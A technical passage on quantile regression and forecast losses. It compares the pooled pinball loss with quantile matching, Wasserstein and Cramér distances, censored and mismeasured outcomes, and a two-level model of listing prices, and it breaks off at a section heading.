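Economists face this problem whenever official statistics are revised. Hoga and Dimitriadis studied US GDP growth using the first three published estimates for each quarter and the latest figures as of September 2020. For the first quarter of 2008, the first three estimates were positive, but the September 2020 figure was a decline of almost 2.5 per cent.

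True growth is never observed, so Hoga and Dimitriadis could not check directly whether the first estimate is unbiased. They instead tested whether past information could predict the differences between six growth measures, four from these releases and two that use income data. Two of the 75 tests rejected unbiasedness at the 5 per cent level, fewer than one would expect by chance. Economists can therefore train and compare forecasts of mean growth on any of the measures, though later releases make differences between forecasts easier to detect. In all twelve comparisons of shorter-horizon with longer-horizon forecasts, the p-value was lower with the latest figures than with the first estimate.

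None of this carries over to forecasts of the chance of a recession or the 0.1-quantile of growth. If the first estimate is true growth plus an independent error, a quantile model trained on first estimates will be too wide as a forecast of true growth. If revisions instead add information that was missing from the first estimate, first estimates may vary less than true growth, which would make the model too narrow. Neither problem affects an investor whose contract pays out on the first published number, because that number is the outcome. Hoga and Dimitriadis recommend extreme caution with published comparisons that use absolute error, which elicits the median, for mismeasured variables such as inflation and GDP growth.

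### Known transformations of the outcome

The quantile is more robust than the mean to a known, strictly increasing transformation $h$ of the label. Since $h(Y) \le h(q)$ exactly when $Y \le q$, the $\tau$-quantile of $h(Y)$ is $h$ applied to the $\tau$-quantile of $Y$. As with log prices, one can therefore train on $h(Y)$ and apply $h^{-1}$ to the predicted quantile.

The logarithm of the lognormal outcome used earlier has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Its 0.9-quantile is 0.64, and exponentiating that gives the 0.9-quantile of the outcome, $e^{0.64} = 1.90$. Exponentiating the mean of the logarithm gives $e^0 = 1$, which is the median of the outcome, while the mean of the outcome is $e^{0.125} = 1.13$. If prices follow this distribution, exponentiating the forecasts of a model trained with squared error on log prices gives values about 12 per cent below the mean price, even with unlimited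 data.

A decreasing transformation also maps quantiles to quantiles, but level τ becomes 1 − τ. For example, the 0.9-quantile of a runner's speed over a fixed distance is that distance divided by the 0.1-quantile of the time.

The function $h$ may depend on $x$. For example, forecasting models often subtract the average of a series' past values and divide by their standard deviation, which is an increasing, exactly reversible transformation. But if the average or standard deviation includes the future value, the transformation depends on the outcome and the guarantee no longer holds.

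### Censored outcomes

Sometimes observation stops before the outcome occurs. A medical study that ends after 12 months records the time to an event only if the event happens by then, and otherwise records 12 months. The label is $\min(Y, c)$ with $c = 12$. This is a nondecreasing function of the outcome, so the $\tau$-quantile of the label is $\min(Q(\tau), c)$. Quantiles below $c$ are unchanged, and all higher ones become $c$.

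If the time to the event is exponential with mean 10 months, the true deciles from 0.1 to 0.6 run from 1.05 to 9.16 months, and the model recovers them. The true 0.7-, 0.8- and 0.9-quantiles are 12.04, 16.1 and 23.0 months, but the model gives 12 for all three. The mean forecast does worse here, because the average label is 7.0 months instead of 10 and nothing in the forecast indicates the error. The quantile outputs are still useful if the reader knows that 12 means "12 or more".

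Censoring is much more harmful if the cut-off varies between cases and the model isn't told what it is. Suppose follow-up ends at a random time that is independent of the event and exponentially distributed with mean 20 months. The label is then exponential with mean 6.7 months. Its median is 4.6 months instead of 6.9 and its 0.9-quantile is 15.4 instead of 23.0, so the output is too low at every level.

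Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, solve this by censoring the forecast in the same way as the outcome before scoring it. If the cut-off $c$ is known for each case, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau\big(\min(y, c),\, \min(q, c)\big).$$

A case followed for 12 months then has no influence on a forecast of 20 months, because the loss compares two numbers that are both capped at 12.

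Often the cut-off is only partly known. When the event occurs at 5 months, the record shows that follow-up would have lasted at least that long, but not how much longer. For such cases Jonkers and colleagues average the loss over the possible cut-offs. Let $A(t)$ be the probability that follow-up lasts beyond $t$, given $x$, and assume that it varies continuously and that follow-up is independent of the event time given $x$. A recorded time $z$ then has the loss

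$$\tau\,(z - q)_+ \;+\; \delta\,(1-\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{z < q\} \int_z^q \frac{A(t)}{A(z)}\, dt ,$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the event was observed and 0 if the case was censored. Working out the expected value shows that its slope in $q$ is

$$A(q)\,\big(F(q) - \tau\big).$$

This is the slope of the ordinary expected pinball loss, multiplied by the share of cases still under observation at $q$. The minimum is at the true quantile as long as that share is positive. Beyond the longest possible follow-up, the slope is zero and the data contain no information about the quantile. Jonkers and colleagues prove that strictly proper scores likewise recover a whole distribution only on the range that follow-up can reach. The censoring distribution $A$ has to be known or estimated separately from the forecast. In their experiments, scores that took their weights from the forecast being evaluated sometimes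 ranked a wrong forecast above the true distribution.

### Averaging the loss instead of the label

The safe way to use several draws from the conditional distribution, or knowledge of the distribution itself, is the pooled pinball loss, which averages the losses of the draws. Training already minimises the expected loss, so averaging over more draws reduces noise without changing the target.

For squared error, averaging the losses gives the same gradient as averaging the labels. If $Y$ has conditional mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average loss is $(q - \mu)^2 + s^2$, which differs from the loss against the label $\mu$ only by the constant $s^2$. For the pinball loss, minimizing the average loss gives the quantiles of $Y$, but averaging the labels first does not.

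Biswas and El Karoui (2026), in *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models*, apply this to synthetic training data. Real time series are scarce compared with text, so developers generate artificial ones from known random processes. The usual training loss compares the forecasts with the one future the generator produced. But many generators have a formula for the exact distribution of the future given the past, so one can calculate the expected loss over all possible futures without simulating any.

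Write $z = (q - \mu)/s$ for the standardised forecast, and let $f_0$ and $F_0$ be the density and distribution function of the standardised outcome. The expected pinball loss is then

$$s\,\big[m(z) + z\,(F_0(z) - \tau)\big], \qquad m(z) = \int_z^\infty u\, f_0(u)\, du .$$

For a normal distribution, $m(z)$ is the standard normal density at $z$. The slope of this loss in $q$ is still $F_0(z) - \tau$, so the target does not change. Biswas and El Karoui call the procedure *synthetic data distillation*. It requires only the distribution at each time step, not the joint distribution over all future time steps.

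For a standard normal outcome at level 0.9, suppose the current forecast is 1. With a single simulated future, the gradient is −0.9 if the outcome exceeds 1, which has probability 0.16, and +0.1 otherwise. This gradient has mean −0.059 and standard deviation 0.37, about six times the magnitude of the mean. The distilled loss gives a gradient of −0.059 every time.

In general, the covariance of the gradient is the sum of two parts, one from differences between histories and the other from the randomness of the future given the history. Distillation removes the second part by averaging over possible futures, which leaves the gradient's expected value unchanged and never increases its variance. This is an instance of the Rao–Blackwell theorem.

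The generator has the settings of the random process, such as how smooth the series is, while the model has only the past values. Training against the generator's distribution still gives the model the right target, because the loss is averaged over those settings. In Gneiting and Ranjan's example, the outcome's mean $\mu$ is itself random. If the generator computes the expected loss given $\mu$ and the model doesn't have $\mu$ as an input, the slope of the loss at level 0.9, averaged over $\mu$, is $\Phi(q/\sqrt{2}) - 0.9$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The averaged loss is smallest at $q = 1.81$, the correct 0.9 quantile for a forecaster with no information about $\mu$.

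Biswas and El Karoui tested distillation on the five Toto 2.0 architectures, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. They trained each from scratch on series from Gaussian processes, with nine decile outputs, for 300,000 steps of 16 series. The models normalised each series without using the values to be predicted, so the transformation was valid. With distillation, the models reached the final validation loss of ordinary training using 38 to 46 per cent less compute. The billion-parameter model needed 185,000 steps instead of 300,000. Each step took the same compute in both versions, because the means and variances had been computed when the data were generated.

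The speed-up depends on how noisy the gradients were. In that experiment, the loss covered only a hidden stretch of each series, and the speed-up was between 1.6 and 1.85 times. When the loss covered every position, so that each step already averaged over many outcomes, the speed-up fell to between 1.19 and 1.33 times. In a shorter set of runs with one model, it fell from 1.26 times with batches of 64 series to 1.13 times with batches of 512. Final accuracy improved modestly, by about 1 to 2 per cent on the hidden stretches and at most 0.4 per cent with every position scored.

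The validation series came from the same generator as the training series, so these results concern how quickly a model learns a known family of processes. Production models also train on real series. Nobody knows the distribution of the future for those, so training falls back on the ordinary pinball loss on the observed value. For generators without a usable formula, Biswas and El Karoui suggest simulating many futures from the same history and averaging the loss over them.

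### Labels built from the model's own estimates

In reinforcement learning, part of the label often comes from the model itself. Quantile temporal-difference learning, which Will Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates $m$ quantiles of the return from each state, at the levels $(2i-1)/(2m)$ for $i$ from 1 to $m$. After a transition with reward $R$, it uses $R + \gamma\theta'$ as the label, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\theta'$ is one of the next state's $m$ estimates, picked at random (in practice the algorithm averages the update over all $m$). The loss elicits the quantiles of this label, so learning can settle only at a fixed point, where the estimates equal the quantiles of the labels they produce. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to such fixed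 points, of which there may be several if some quantiles are not unique. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, always take the smallest quantile, which leaves exactly one fixed point, because a full update then shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$. The fixed point's largest error is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error from replacing the true return distribution by its $m$ quantiles. This error can be large when there are few levels. For example, if a single state always leads back to itself, with exponential rewards of mean 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate with one level converges to $0.69/(1 - 0.9) = 6.9$, while the true median return is about 9.8. Cheng and Zhang show that the error in estimating the fixed point from $n$ samples of each action in each state shrinks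 like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and does not grow with $m$ if the reward densities stay above a positive constant. More samples do not change the fixed point, so getting from 6.9 to 9.8 in the example takes more levels.

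## Two ways to use several outcomes per case

Developers who know the process behind a synthetic series can average the loss over every possible future. Real data contain only a handful of outcomes per case, such as the monthly prices of one Airbnb listing. Two methods use all of these outcomes. The pooled pinball loss averages the loss over the raw outcomes, while quantile matching uses squared or absolute error to train each predicted quantile towards the case's empirical quantile. To compare them, suppose for now that $x$ fully determines the distribution, so every outcome of a case with input $x$ has distribution $F(y \mid x)$, and two cases with the same input differ only by chance.

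If 200 listings have the same description and one price each, the pooled loss moves the output at level 0.9 to the 0.9-quantile of the 200 prices. Under quantile matching, each listing's empirical quantile is its only price at every level, so all 99 outputs go to the mean of the 200 prices with squared error, or to their median with absolute error. The results differ because pooling combines the outcomes of different cases before taking a quantile, whereas matching takes each case's quantile first.

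### The pooled loss

Let case $i$ have $M_i$ outcomes, and let $\hat F_i(q)$ be the share of them at or below $q$. The average pinball loss of a forecast $q$ at level $\tau$ over these outcomes has slope $\hat F_i(q) - \tau$. In the invented listing with prices of 90, 100, 110, 130 and 180 dollars, four of the five prices are at or below a forecast of 150. The slope at level 0.9 is therefore 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so training raises the forecast.

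Each outcome is at or below $q$ with probability $F(q \mid x)$, so the expected share is also $F(q \mid x)$, whether the case has one outcome or twelve. The expected slope is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat F_i(q) \mid x\big] - \tau = F(q \mid x) - \tau ,$$

the same as for a single outcome, and the minimiser is the true quantile for every $M_i$. With $M_i = 1$ the recipe is ordinary quantile regression. The argument uses only the distribution of each outcome on its own, so the outcomes of a case need not be independent. If a host rarely changes the price, twelve months of data say little more than one, but the target stays the same.

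The number of outcomes may differ between cases and may depend on $x$, but given $x$ it must not depend on the outcomes. Suppose that, among flats with the same description, the cheap ones leave the site after a couple of months. A rule that keeps only listings with at least four prices, like the one Zhu and colleagues use, then removes many of the cheap flats, and the model learns the prices of the flats that stay.

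When $M_i$ varies, we have to choose how much each case counts. Averaging within each case first gives every listing the same weight, while averaging over all prices at once weights each listing in proportion to $M_i$. A model that can represent any function of $x$ reaches the same quantiles either way, but a restricted model does not. Suppose half the listings are studios with four prices each, uniform between 0 and 100 dollars, and half are houses with twelve prices each, uniform between 100 and 200. A model that can tell them apart predicts medians of 50 and 150 under both weightings. A model that has to give one median for all listings predicts 100 if each listing counts once and 133 if each price counts once, because three quarters of the prices belong to houses. The first is the median price for a randomly chosen listing and the second is the median for a randomly chosen price, so the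 right weighting depends on what the forecast is for.

Noise also affects the choice of weights. If a case's outcomes are independent, its gradient at the true quantile has variance $\tau(1-\tau)/M_i$. At level 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.1 for nine outcomes and 0.3 for one. With independent outcomes, weights proportional to $M_i$ use the data most efficiently among cases with the same $x$. But if the indicators for whether each outcome is at or below the quantile have correlation 0.5 within a case, a listing with twelve prices should get only about 1.15 times the weight of a listing with four.

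### What quantile matching approximates

The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ between two distributions on the line is

$$W_p(F, G) = \left(\int_0^1 \big|Q_F(u) - Q_G(u)\big|^p\, du\right)^{1/p}.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_p$ measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If $d$ is the distance each unit of probability moves, $W_p^p$ is the smallest possible average of $d^p$. For one case, averaging the absolute differences between 99 predicted quantiles and the 99 corresponding empirical quantiles approximates $W_1$ between the forecast and the empirical distribution, and averaging the squared differences approximates $W_2^2$.

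The loss measures the distance to an empirical distribution that varies from case to case, not to the true distribution we want to match. It has a separate term for each quantile level, so the output that minimizes it at each level is the mean of the empirical quantile under squared error and its median under absolute error. Zhu and colleagues prove that, at levels away from 0 and 1 where the density is positive, both converge to the true quantile as $M$ grows.

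For finite $M$ both are generally off. Take a standard normal outcome, nine outcomes per case and level 0.9, where the true quantile is 1.28. Under the strict definition, the label (the largest outcome) has mean 1.49 and median 1.45. With linear interpolation (type 7), its mean is 1.04. One definition puts the output too high and the other too low:

| Outcomes per case | Squared-error target at level 0.9, strict definition | Squared-error target at level 0.9, linear interpolation |
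|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 99 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 999 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The errors shrink roughly as $1/M$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{M}$ bias of the pinball loss on empirical quantiles.

The extreme levels are worse, because no empirical quantile can exceed the largest outcome in its case. With four outcomes and linear interpolation, the label at level 0.99 is 0.97 times the largest outcome plus 0.03 times the second-largest. Its mean is 1.01, while the true 0.99-quantile is 2.33. About 16 per cent of outcomes exceed the predicted 99th percentile, and the nominal 98 per cent interval covers 69 per cent of them.

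### Why the matched distribution is too narrow

The target of 1.49 may suggest that matching sometimes widens the forecast. At a single level it can, but under squared error and the strict definition, the forecast distribution as a whole always has too little variance. Let $\hat Q(u)$ be the empirical quantile and $\bar Q(u)$ its mean, which is the target. At each level,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(u)^2\big] = \bar Q(u)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\hat Q(u).$$

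Now average over all levels. The average of $\hat Q(u)^2$ is the mean square of the case's outcomes, and its expected value is $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. The forecast also has the correct mean. Subtracting the squared mean from both sides gives

$$\text{variance of the forecast} = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{Var}\,\hat Q(u)\, du .$$

The forecast's variance is therefore too small by exactly the sampling variance of the empirical quantiles. For a standard normal outcome, whose variance is 1, the forecast's variance is 0 with one outcome per case, 0.57 with four and 0.77 with nine. Linear interpolation reduces it further, to 0.33 with four outcomes.

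The output of 1.49 is consistent with this explanation because, with nine outcomes, the strict definition gives the same label at every level above 8/9. The true quantiles at those levels average 1.70, and 1.49 is too high at level 0.9 but much too low near level 1.

A label can also rest on fewer outcomes than it seems to. *TS-Memory* (Lyu, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a frozen time-series foundation model to new data by adding a small network. For each training window, the method retrieves similar past windows, weights them by closeness and computes weighted empirical quantiles of the outcomes that followed. The network learns to match these quantiles under the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. It also trains on the observed outcome with the ordinary pinball loss.

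The matching term applies only where the retrieved median beat the frozen model. Its weight rises with the largest single weight among the neighbours, which the method treats as a measure of confidence. But if one neighbour holds 90 per cent of the weight, at least eight of the nine deciles equal that neighbour's value. So the matching term is strongest where the labels carry the least information about spread. The pinball term works against this. Lyu and colleagues report better point and probabilistic forecasts than those of the frozen models.

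### Distances that work with few observations

Climate scientists face the same question when they compare a simulated distribution with a short weather record. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, asked which distances between distributions treat the true one fairly. Let $F$ be the true distribution, $G$ any forecast, and $\hat F_k$ the empirical distribution of $k$ independent observations from $F$. They call a distance $d$ *k-proper* if

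$$\mathbb{E}\, d(F, \hat F_k) \le \mathbb{E}\, d(G, \hat F_k)$$

for all $F$ and $G$. In other words, no forecast can come closer to the data on average than the true distribution. If the inequality holds only in the limit of large $k$, the distance is *asymptotically proper*.

Every proper scoring rule yields a distance that passes this test for every $k$. Let $s(G, y)$ be the score of forecast $G$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $s(G, F)$ be its expected value when $y$ comes from $F$. The distance is the excess score $d(G, F) = s(G, F) - s(F, F)$. Putting the empirical distribution in place of $F$ gives

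$$d(G, \hat F_k) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} s(G, y_i) \;-\; s(\hat F_k, \hat F_k).$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast, so it does not affect which forecast is best. The first term has expected value $s(G, F)$, which is smallest at $G = F$ because the score is proper. As with the pooled loss, the observations must have the right distribution but need not be independent.

The pooled pinball loss is an instance of this. Averaged over a grid it is a proper score, so the distance that comes with it is $k$-proper for every $k$. Averaged over all levels it is half the CRPS, and the distance that belongs to the CRPS is the integrated quadratic distance, also known as the Cramér distance:

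$$\int \big(G(t) - \hat F_k(t)\big)^2 dt .$$

Training on raw outcomes therefore also brings the forecast close to each case's empirical distribution, but it measures closeness differently than matching does.

### The Wasserstein counterexample

The first-order Wasserstein distance is not $k$-proper. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show this with an outcome that is uniform between 0 and 1 and a single observation $y$. The distance from a forecast to $y$ is the average distance between $y$ and a random draw from the forecast. For a point mass at one half, this is $|y - \tfrac12|$, which averages 1/4 over the possible outcomes. For the true distribution, it averages 1/3, the expected distance between two independent uniform numbers, so the point mass scores better than the true distribution.

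The CRPS corrects for this by subtracting half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, which rewards spread. This term is 1/6 for the uniform distribution and zero for the point mass, so the truth scores 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 and the point mass still scores 1/4.

A second formula for $W_1$ shows why the problem persists with more observations. In one dimension $W_1$ is also the area between the two distribution functions,

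$$W_1(G, \hat F_k) = \int \big|G(t) - \hat F_k(t)\big|\, dt ,$$

which differs from the integrated quadratic distance only in having an absolute value where the other has a square. At any threshold $t$, the share $\hat F_k(t)$ has mean $F(t)$. Squared error elicits the mean, so the best forecast is $G(t) = F(t)$ for every $k$. Absolute error elicits the median of the share, which is not generally $F(t)$. With nine observations, the median share is zero wherever $F(t)$ is below 0.074, because more than half of all samples of nine then have nothing at or below $t$. The best forecast gives these values no probability at all, and the same happens at the top. For a standard normal outcome it ends at −1.45 and 1.45, the medians of the smallest and largest of nine outcomes, even though 15 per cent of outcomes fall outside.

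For larger $k$, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues tried a forecast with equal probability on the points $1/(k+1), 2/(k+1), \dots, k/(k+1)$. These points are the expected values of the sorted observations, so this forecast is the target of squared-error matching. With two observations, its expected $W_1$ distance is 0.198, compared with 0.229 for the true uniform distribution. In their simulations, it scored better than the true distribution for every $k$ up to 25.

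The distance is asymptotically proper, so the problem goes away with enough observations. But the length of the record often limits $k$. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compared fifteen climate models on annual maximum temperatures in Europe from 1961 to 1990, which gives only 30 values for each place. They recommend distances that are $k$-proper for every $k$, because it is hard to judge whether a given $k$ is large enough for the limit to apply.

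### The same bias in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers ran into the problem when training generative models with the Wasserstein distance, a popular new loss in 2017 that they usually estimated from small samples. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* that the average gradient from samples can differ from the gradient of the true distance, so training can converge to the wrong distribution.

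In their example, an outcome is 1 with probability $\theta^*$ and 0 otherwise, and a model predicts this probability as $\theta$. The Wasserstein loss against a sample is the absolute difference between $\theta$ and the share of ones in the sample, so the expected loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the median of that share. If $\theta^*$ is 0.3 and each sample has one observation, the expected loss is $0.3 + 0.4\,\theta$, and the model learns to predict 0. With samples of nine, it also learns to predict 0 for an event with probability 0.05, because 63 per cent of such samples contain no ones. Larger samples help for any given event, but at every sample size the model learns to predict 0 for events that are rare enough.

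Bellemare and colleagues proposed the Cramér distance as a replacement and proved that its sample gradients are unbiased. In one experiment, a network predicted a song's release year as a distribution over the years from 1922 to 2011. Training on the Cramér distance gave a lower test error than training on the sample Wasserstein loss, even when they measured the error by the sample Wasserstein loss. *Demystifying MMD GANs* later studied generative adversarial networks, where a second network estimates the distance. It shows that the gradients are unbiased when the second network is fixed, and that the bias enters when that network learns from samples.

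Minimising the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution is still sensible, and the pinball loss on raw outcomes can do this. If a forecast consists of $K$ equally likely values, the values that bring it closest to the true distribution in $W_1$ are that distribution's quantiles at levels $1/(2K), 3/(2K), \dots, (2K-1)/(2K)$. Pooled quantile regression on those levels finds them from samples of any size. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) built a learning algorithm on this fact.

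### The case for matching

Matching is convenient because each case becomes a vector of 99 numbers, however many outcomes it has, and the loss compares two vectors of the same length. Even when only quantiles are available, as in published statistics, one can often do better than matching by treating the 99 empirical quantiles of a case as 99 outcomes and pooling their pinball losses. Under the strict definition with nine outcomes per case, each outcome appears exactly eleven times among the 99 quantiles, so the result equals the pooled loss on the original outcomes. With interpolated quantiles, the result is an approximation that loses some spread.

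A more substantial argument is that absolute error is robust to outliers, which is partly why Zhu and colleagues favour it. How much this helps depends on where the bad data are. Suppose the outcome is standard normal, with 99 outcomes per case, and in 5 per cent of cases every outcome is a placeholder far above any real value. The pooled loss elicits the 0.9-quantile of the contaminated data, which is the 0.947-quantile of the real outcomes, so its target moves from 1.28 to 1.62. Absolute-error matching under the strict definition takes a median across cases, and its target moves only from 1.30 to 1.31. The target of squared-error matching is a mean across cases, so it moves without limit as the placeholder value grows.

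If instead 5 per cent of the outcomes in every case are faulty, absolute-error matching gives 1.65 and the pooled loss 1.62, so the advantage disappears. A median across cases also ignores a minority of unusual cases even when they are genuine.

Matching works best with large groups, which is where economists use it. *IV Quantile Regression for Group-Level Treatments* (Chetverikov, Larsen and Palmer, 2016) studies how a policy or shock that affects a whole group changes the distribution of outcomes inside it. The simplest version of the method computes a quantile of the outcomes in each group and then regresses these quantiles on group characteristics, which is squared-error matching with a linear model. When the characteristics are correlated with unobserved differences between groups, the second step uses instrumental variables. The paper applies the method to the effect of Chinese import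 competition on wages in 722 local labour markets over two decades. The smallest group has 543 workers.

Chetverikov and colleagues state that the method is inconsistent if group sizes stay bounded while the number of groups grows. They contrast this with regression on group means, which works with small groups because a sample mean is unbiased at any size. Their condition for valid inference with $G$ groups, the smallest of size $N$, is

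$$\frac{G^{2/3} \log N}{N} \to 0 .$$

Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *IV regression with distribution-valued outcomes*, explain where the power 2/3 comes from. They treat the method as regression with whole distributions as outcomes, under the Wasserstein distance of order 2. The Bahadur representation splits the error in each group's empirical quantile into a main term with mean zero, which averages out across groups, and a remainder, which may not. The remainder is about $N^{-3/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and has to be small relative to the regression's sampling error of about $G^{-1/2}$, so $N$ must grow faster than $G^{2/3}$. If the researcher observes every worker in each group, the group quantiles are exact and no condition on group size is needed. Melly and Pons (2025), in *Minimum Distance Estimation of Quantile Panel Data Models*, relax the growth condition for a related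 two-step estimator.

The ratio in this condition is about 1.5 for the wage data and about 2,900 for Zhu and colleagues' Airbnb training set, which has 768,001 listings with as few as four prices each. The theory gives no threshold for the ratio, but it clearly gives no assurance that four prices per listing are enough.

Economists choose this method mainly because groups differ in ways that the covariates do not capture. Without such differences, as assumed here, Chetverikov and colleagues found in simulations that ordinary quantile regression on the pooled data did better than their estimator. In large-sample theory, the leading error of the averaged group quantiles is of the same order, $1/\sqrt{GN}$, as when all the observations go into one regression, so matching has no compensating advantage in precision.

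The growth condition requires the bias to be smaller than the sampling error, which shrinks as groups are added. This is stricter than a forecaster needs, because a forecaster can accept a bias below a fixed tolerance. For a standard normal outcome with 100 observations per case and linear interpolation, squared-error matching gives a 0.9-quantile of 1.26 instead of 1.28, which is accurate enough for most purposes. It gives a 0.99-quantile of 2.15 instead of 2.33, and outcomes exceed that value 1.6 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent.

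## Variation within and between cases: a test on listing prices

The comparison of pooling with matching assumed that two cases with the same input have the same distribution, but this does not hold for real listings. Two flats can have identical descriptions, yet one costs about 80 dollars in most months and the other about 140, because of a view or a renovation that neither description mentions. Each flat's price also varies around its own level over the year. "The price distribution for this description" can therefore mean the prices of all such flats together, or the prices of one such flat over time. With enough prices per flat, the biases described in the previous two sections fade, but this ambiguity remains.

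### Four targets in a two-level model

A model with two sources of variation is enough to show how the recipes differ. Given the text $x$, a flat has a log-price level $A$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\omega^2$. Its observed log prices are $A$ plus independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Here $\omega$ measures how much flats with the same description differ, and $\sigma$ measures how much one flat's price moves. On the log scale, a spread of 0.1 means roughly 10 per cent. The standard normal $\tau$-quantile is denoted by $z$.

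If every flat has many prices, its empirical $\tau$-quantile is close to $A + \sigma z$ and its median is close to $A$. Each target follows from these approximations by a short calculation.

- Pooled pinball loss. A price from a random flat is the sum of two independent normal variables, with variance $\omega^2 + \sigma^2$. The target is $\mu + z\sqrt{\omega^2 + \sigma^2}$, whatever the number of prices per flat.
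- Pinball loss on the median. The label is $A$, so the target is the $\tau$-quantile of $A$, which is $\mu + z\,\omega$.
- Pinball loss on the empirical quantile. The label is $A + \sigma z$, which is normal with mean $\mu + \sigma z$ and standard deviation $\omega$. Its $\tau$-quantile is $\mu + z\,(\omega + \sigma)$. The level counts once within the flat and once more between flats.
- Quantile matching. The label is again $A + \sigma z$, but the loss elicits its mean or median, and both are $\mu + z\,\sigma$.

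With $\omega = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, and a typical price of 100 dollars, the recipes give four different forecasts:

| Recipe | Multiple of $z$ | Value here | Forecast 0.9-quantile | Coverage of the nominal 80% interval for a new flat's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled pinball loss | $\sqrt{\omega^2+\sigma^2}$ | 0.5 | 190 dollars | 80% |
| Pinball loss on the median | $\omega$ | 0.4 | 167 dollars | 69% |
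| Pinball loss on empirical quantiles | $\omega+\sigma$ | 0.7 | 245 dollars | 93% |
| Quantile matching | $\sigma$ | 0.3 | 147 dollars | 56% |

As in the earlier large-sample results, setting $\omega$ to zero makes the median label collapse to a point and the other three recipes agree. If $\sigma$ is zero instead, no flat ever changes its price. Matching then collapses to a point, and the three pinball recipes agree because each flat's label is the same number at every level.

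### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

Nothing in this depends much on normality. Let $F_A$ and $Q_A$ be the distribution function and quantile function of a flat with level $A$. The distribution of a price given the text is a mixture over flats,

$$F(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[F_A(y) \mid x\big],$$

and the pooled loss elicits its quantiles. Squared-error matching, with many prices per flat, instead gives

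$$\bar Q(\tau \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_A(\tau) \mid x\big].$$

On a chart of the flats' distribution functions, the mixture averages them vertically, at a fixed price, while matching averages them horizontally, at a fixed level.

The mixture and the averaged quantile function can describe very different distributions. Suppose half the flats with some description have prices uniform between 90 and 110 dollars, and the other half have prices uniform between 190 and 210. The mixture has two humps and a 0.9-quantile of 206. The averaged quantile function is that of a uniform distribution between 140 and 160, where no flat is priced, and its 0.9-quantile is 158.

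Van Dijcke and Wüthrich put the general fact in one phrase: "quantiles of a mixture are not mixtures of quantiles". They describe the averaged quantile function as a barycentre, meaning the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance to the individual ones. Its variance is always at most that of the mixture, and the gap has a simple form. Write $\bar F$ for the distribution with quantile function $\bar Q$. The calculation that gave the missing variance for small samples, now applied to differences between flats, gives

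$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar F) + \mathbb{E}\big[W_2^2(F_A, \bar F) \mid x\big].$$

In the two-level model this becomes $\omega^2 + \sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + \omega^2$. The missing part doesn't shrink with more prices per flat, because it measures how much the flats differ.

Someone who has only the description and wants to know what such a flat will cost, such as a traveller with a budget or a host checking what similar listings charge, needs the mixture. An analyst who wants to know how much a typical host varies the price over a year needs the width of the averaged quantile function, since its centre is only the middle of the flats' levels. Each recipe also does best on the score that fits its purpose. With the numbers above, on the log scale, the pooled recipe has the lowest expected CRPS against a price from a new flat, 0.282 compared with 0.296 for matching. Matching has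 the lowest expected squared Wasserstein distance to the flat's own distribution, 0.16 compared with 0.20 for the pooled recipe.

A third person already knows the flat's past prices and wants to forecast next month's. The right forecast for that person is centred on the flat's own level with spread $\sigma$, and no recipe can produce it from the text alone. Including the past prices in $x$ solves this, because the level is then nearly known, $\omega$ becomes small, and the pooled loss targets the right distribution again.

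Economists often want quantiles averaged over groups. For Chinese import competition, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich target the change in each local labour market's wage quantiles, averaged over markets. That suits a policymaker who asks what happened to the wage distribution in a typical affected region. The mixture problem recurs within each region, because each contains workers with and without a college education. An analysis that holds this mix fixed measures wage responses within each type of worker, but the region's actual wage distribution also changes when the shock drives some workers away. Melly and Pons build quantile versions of the within, between and random-effects estimators, the usual tools for separating variation inside groups from variation between them.

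The sum $\omega + \sigma$ is useful if the levels within and between flats are set separately. *Quantile on Quantiles* (Pons, 2025) proposes a way to study inequality within and between groups together, by running quantile regressions first inside each group and then across groups. In its application to a training programme for firms in Kenya, the largest gains went to successful firms in the best-performing markets. In the listing model, level $\tau_1$ within flats and level $\tau_2$ between them would give $\mu + \sigma z_1 + \omega z_2$, which at high levels describes an expensive month at an expensive flat. The pinball loss on empirical quantiles forces $\tau_1 = \tau_2$, and the mistake is to treat the result as the $\tau$-quantile of the price.

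### The comparison of losses on Airbnb data

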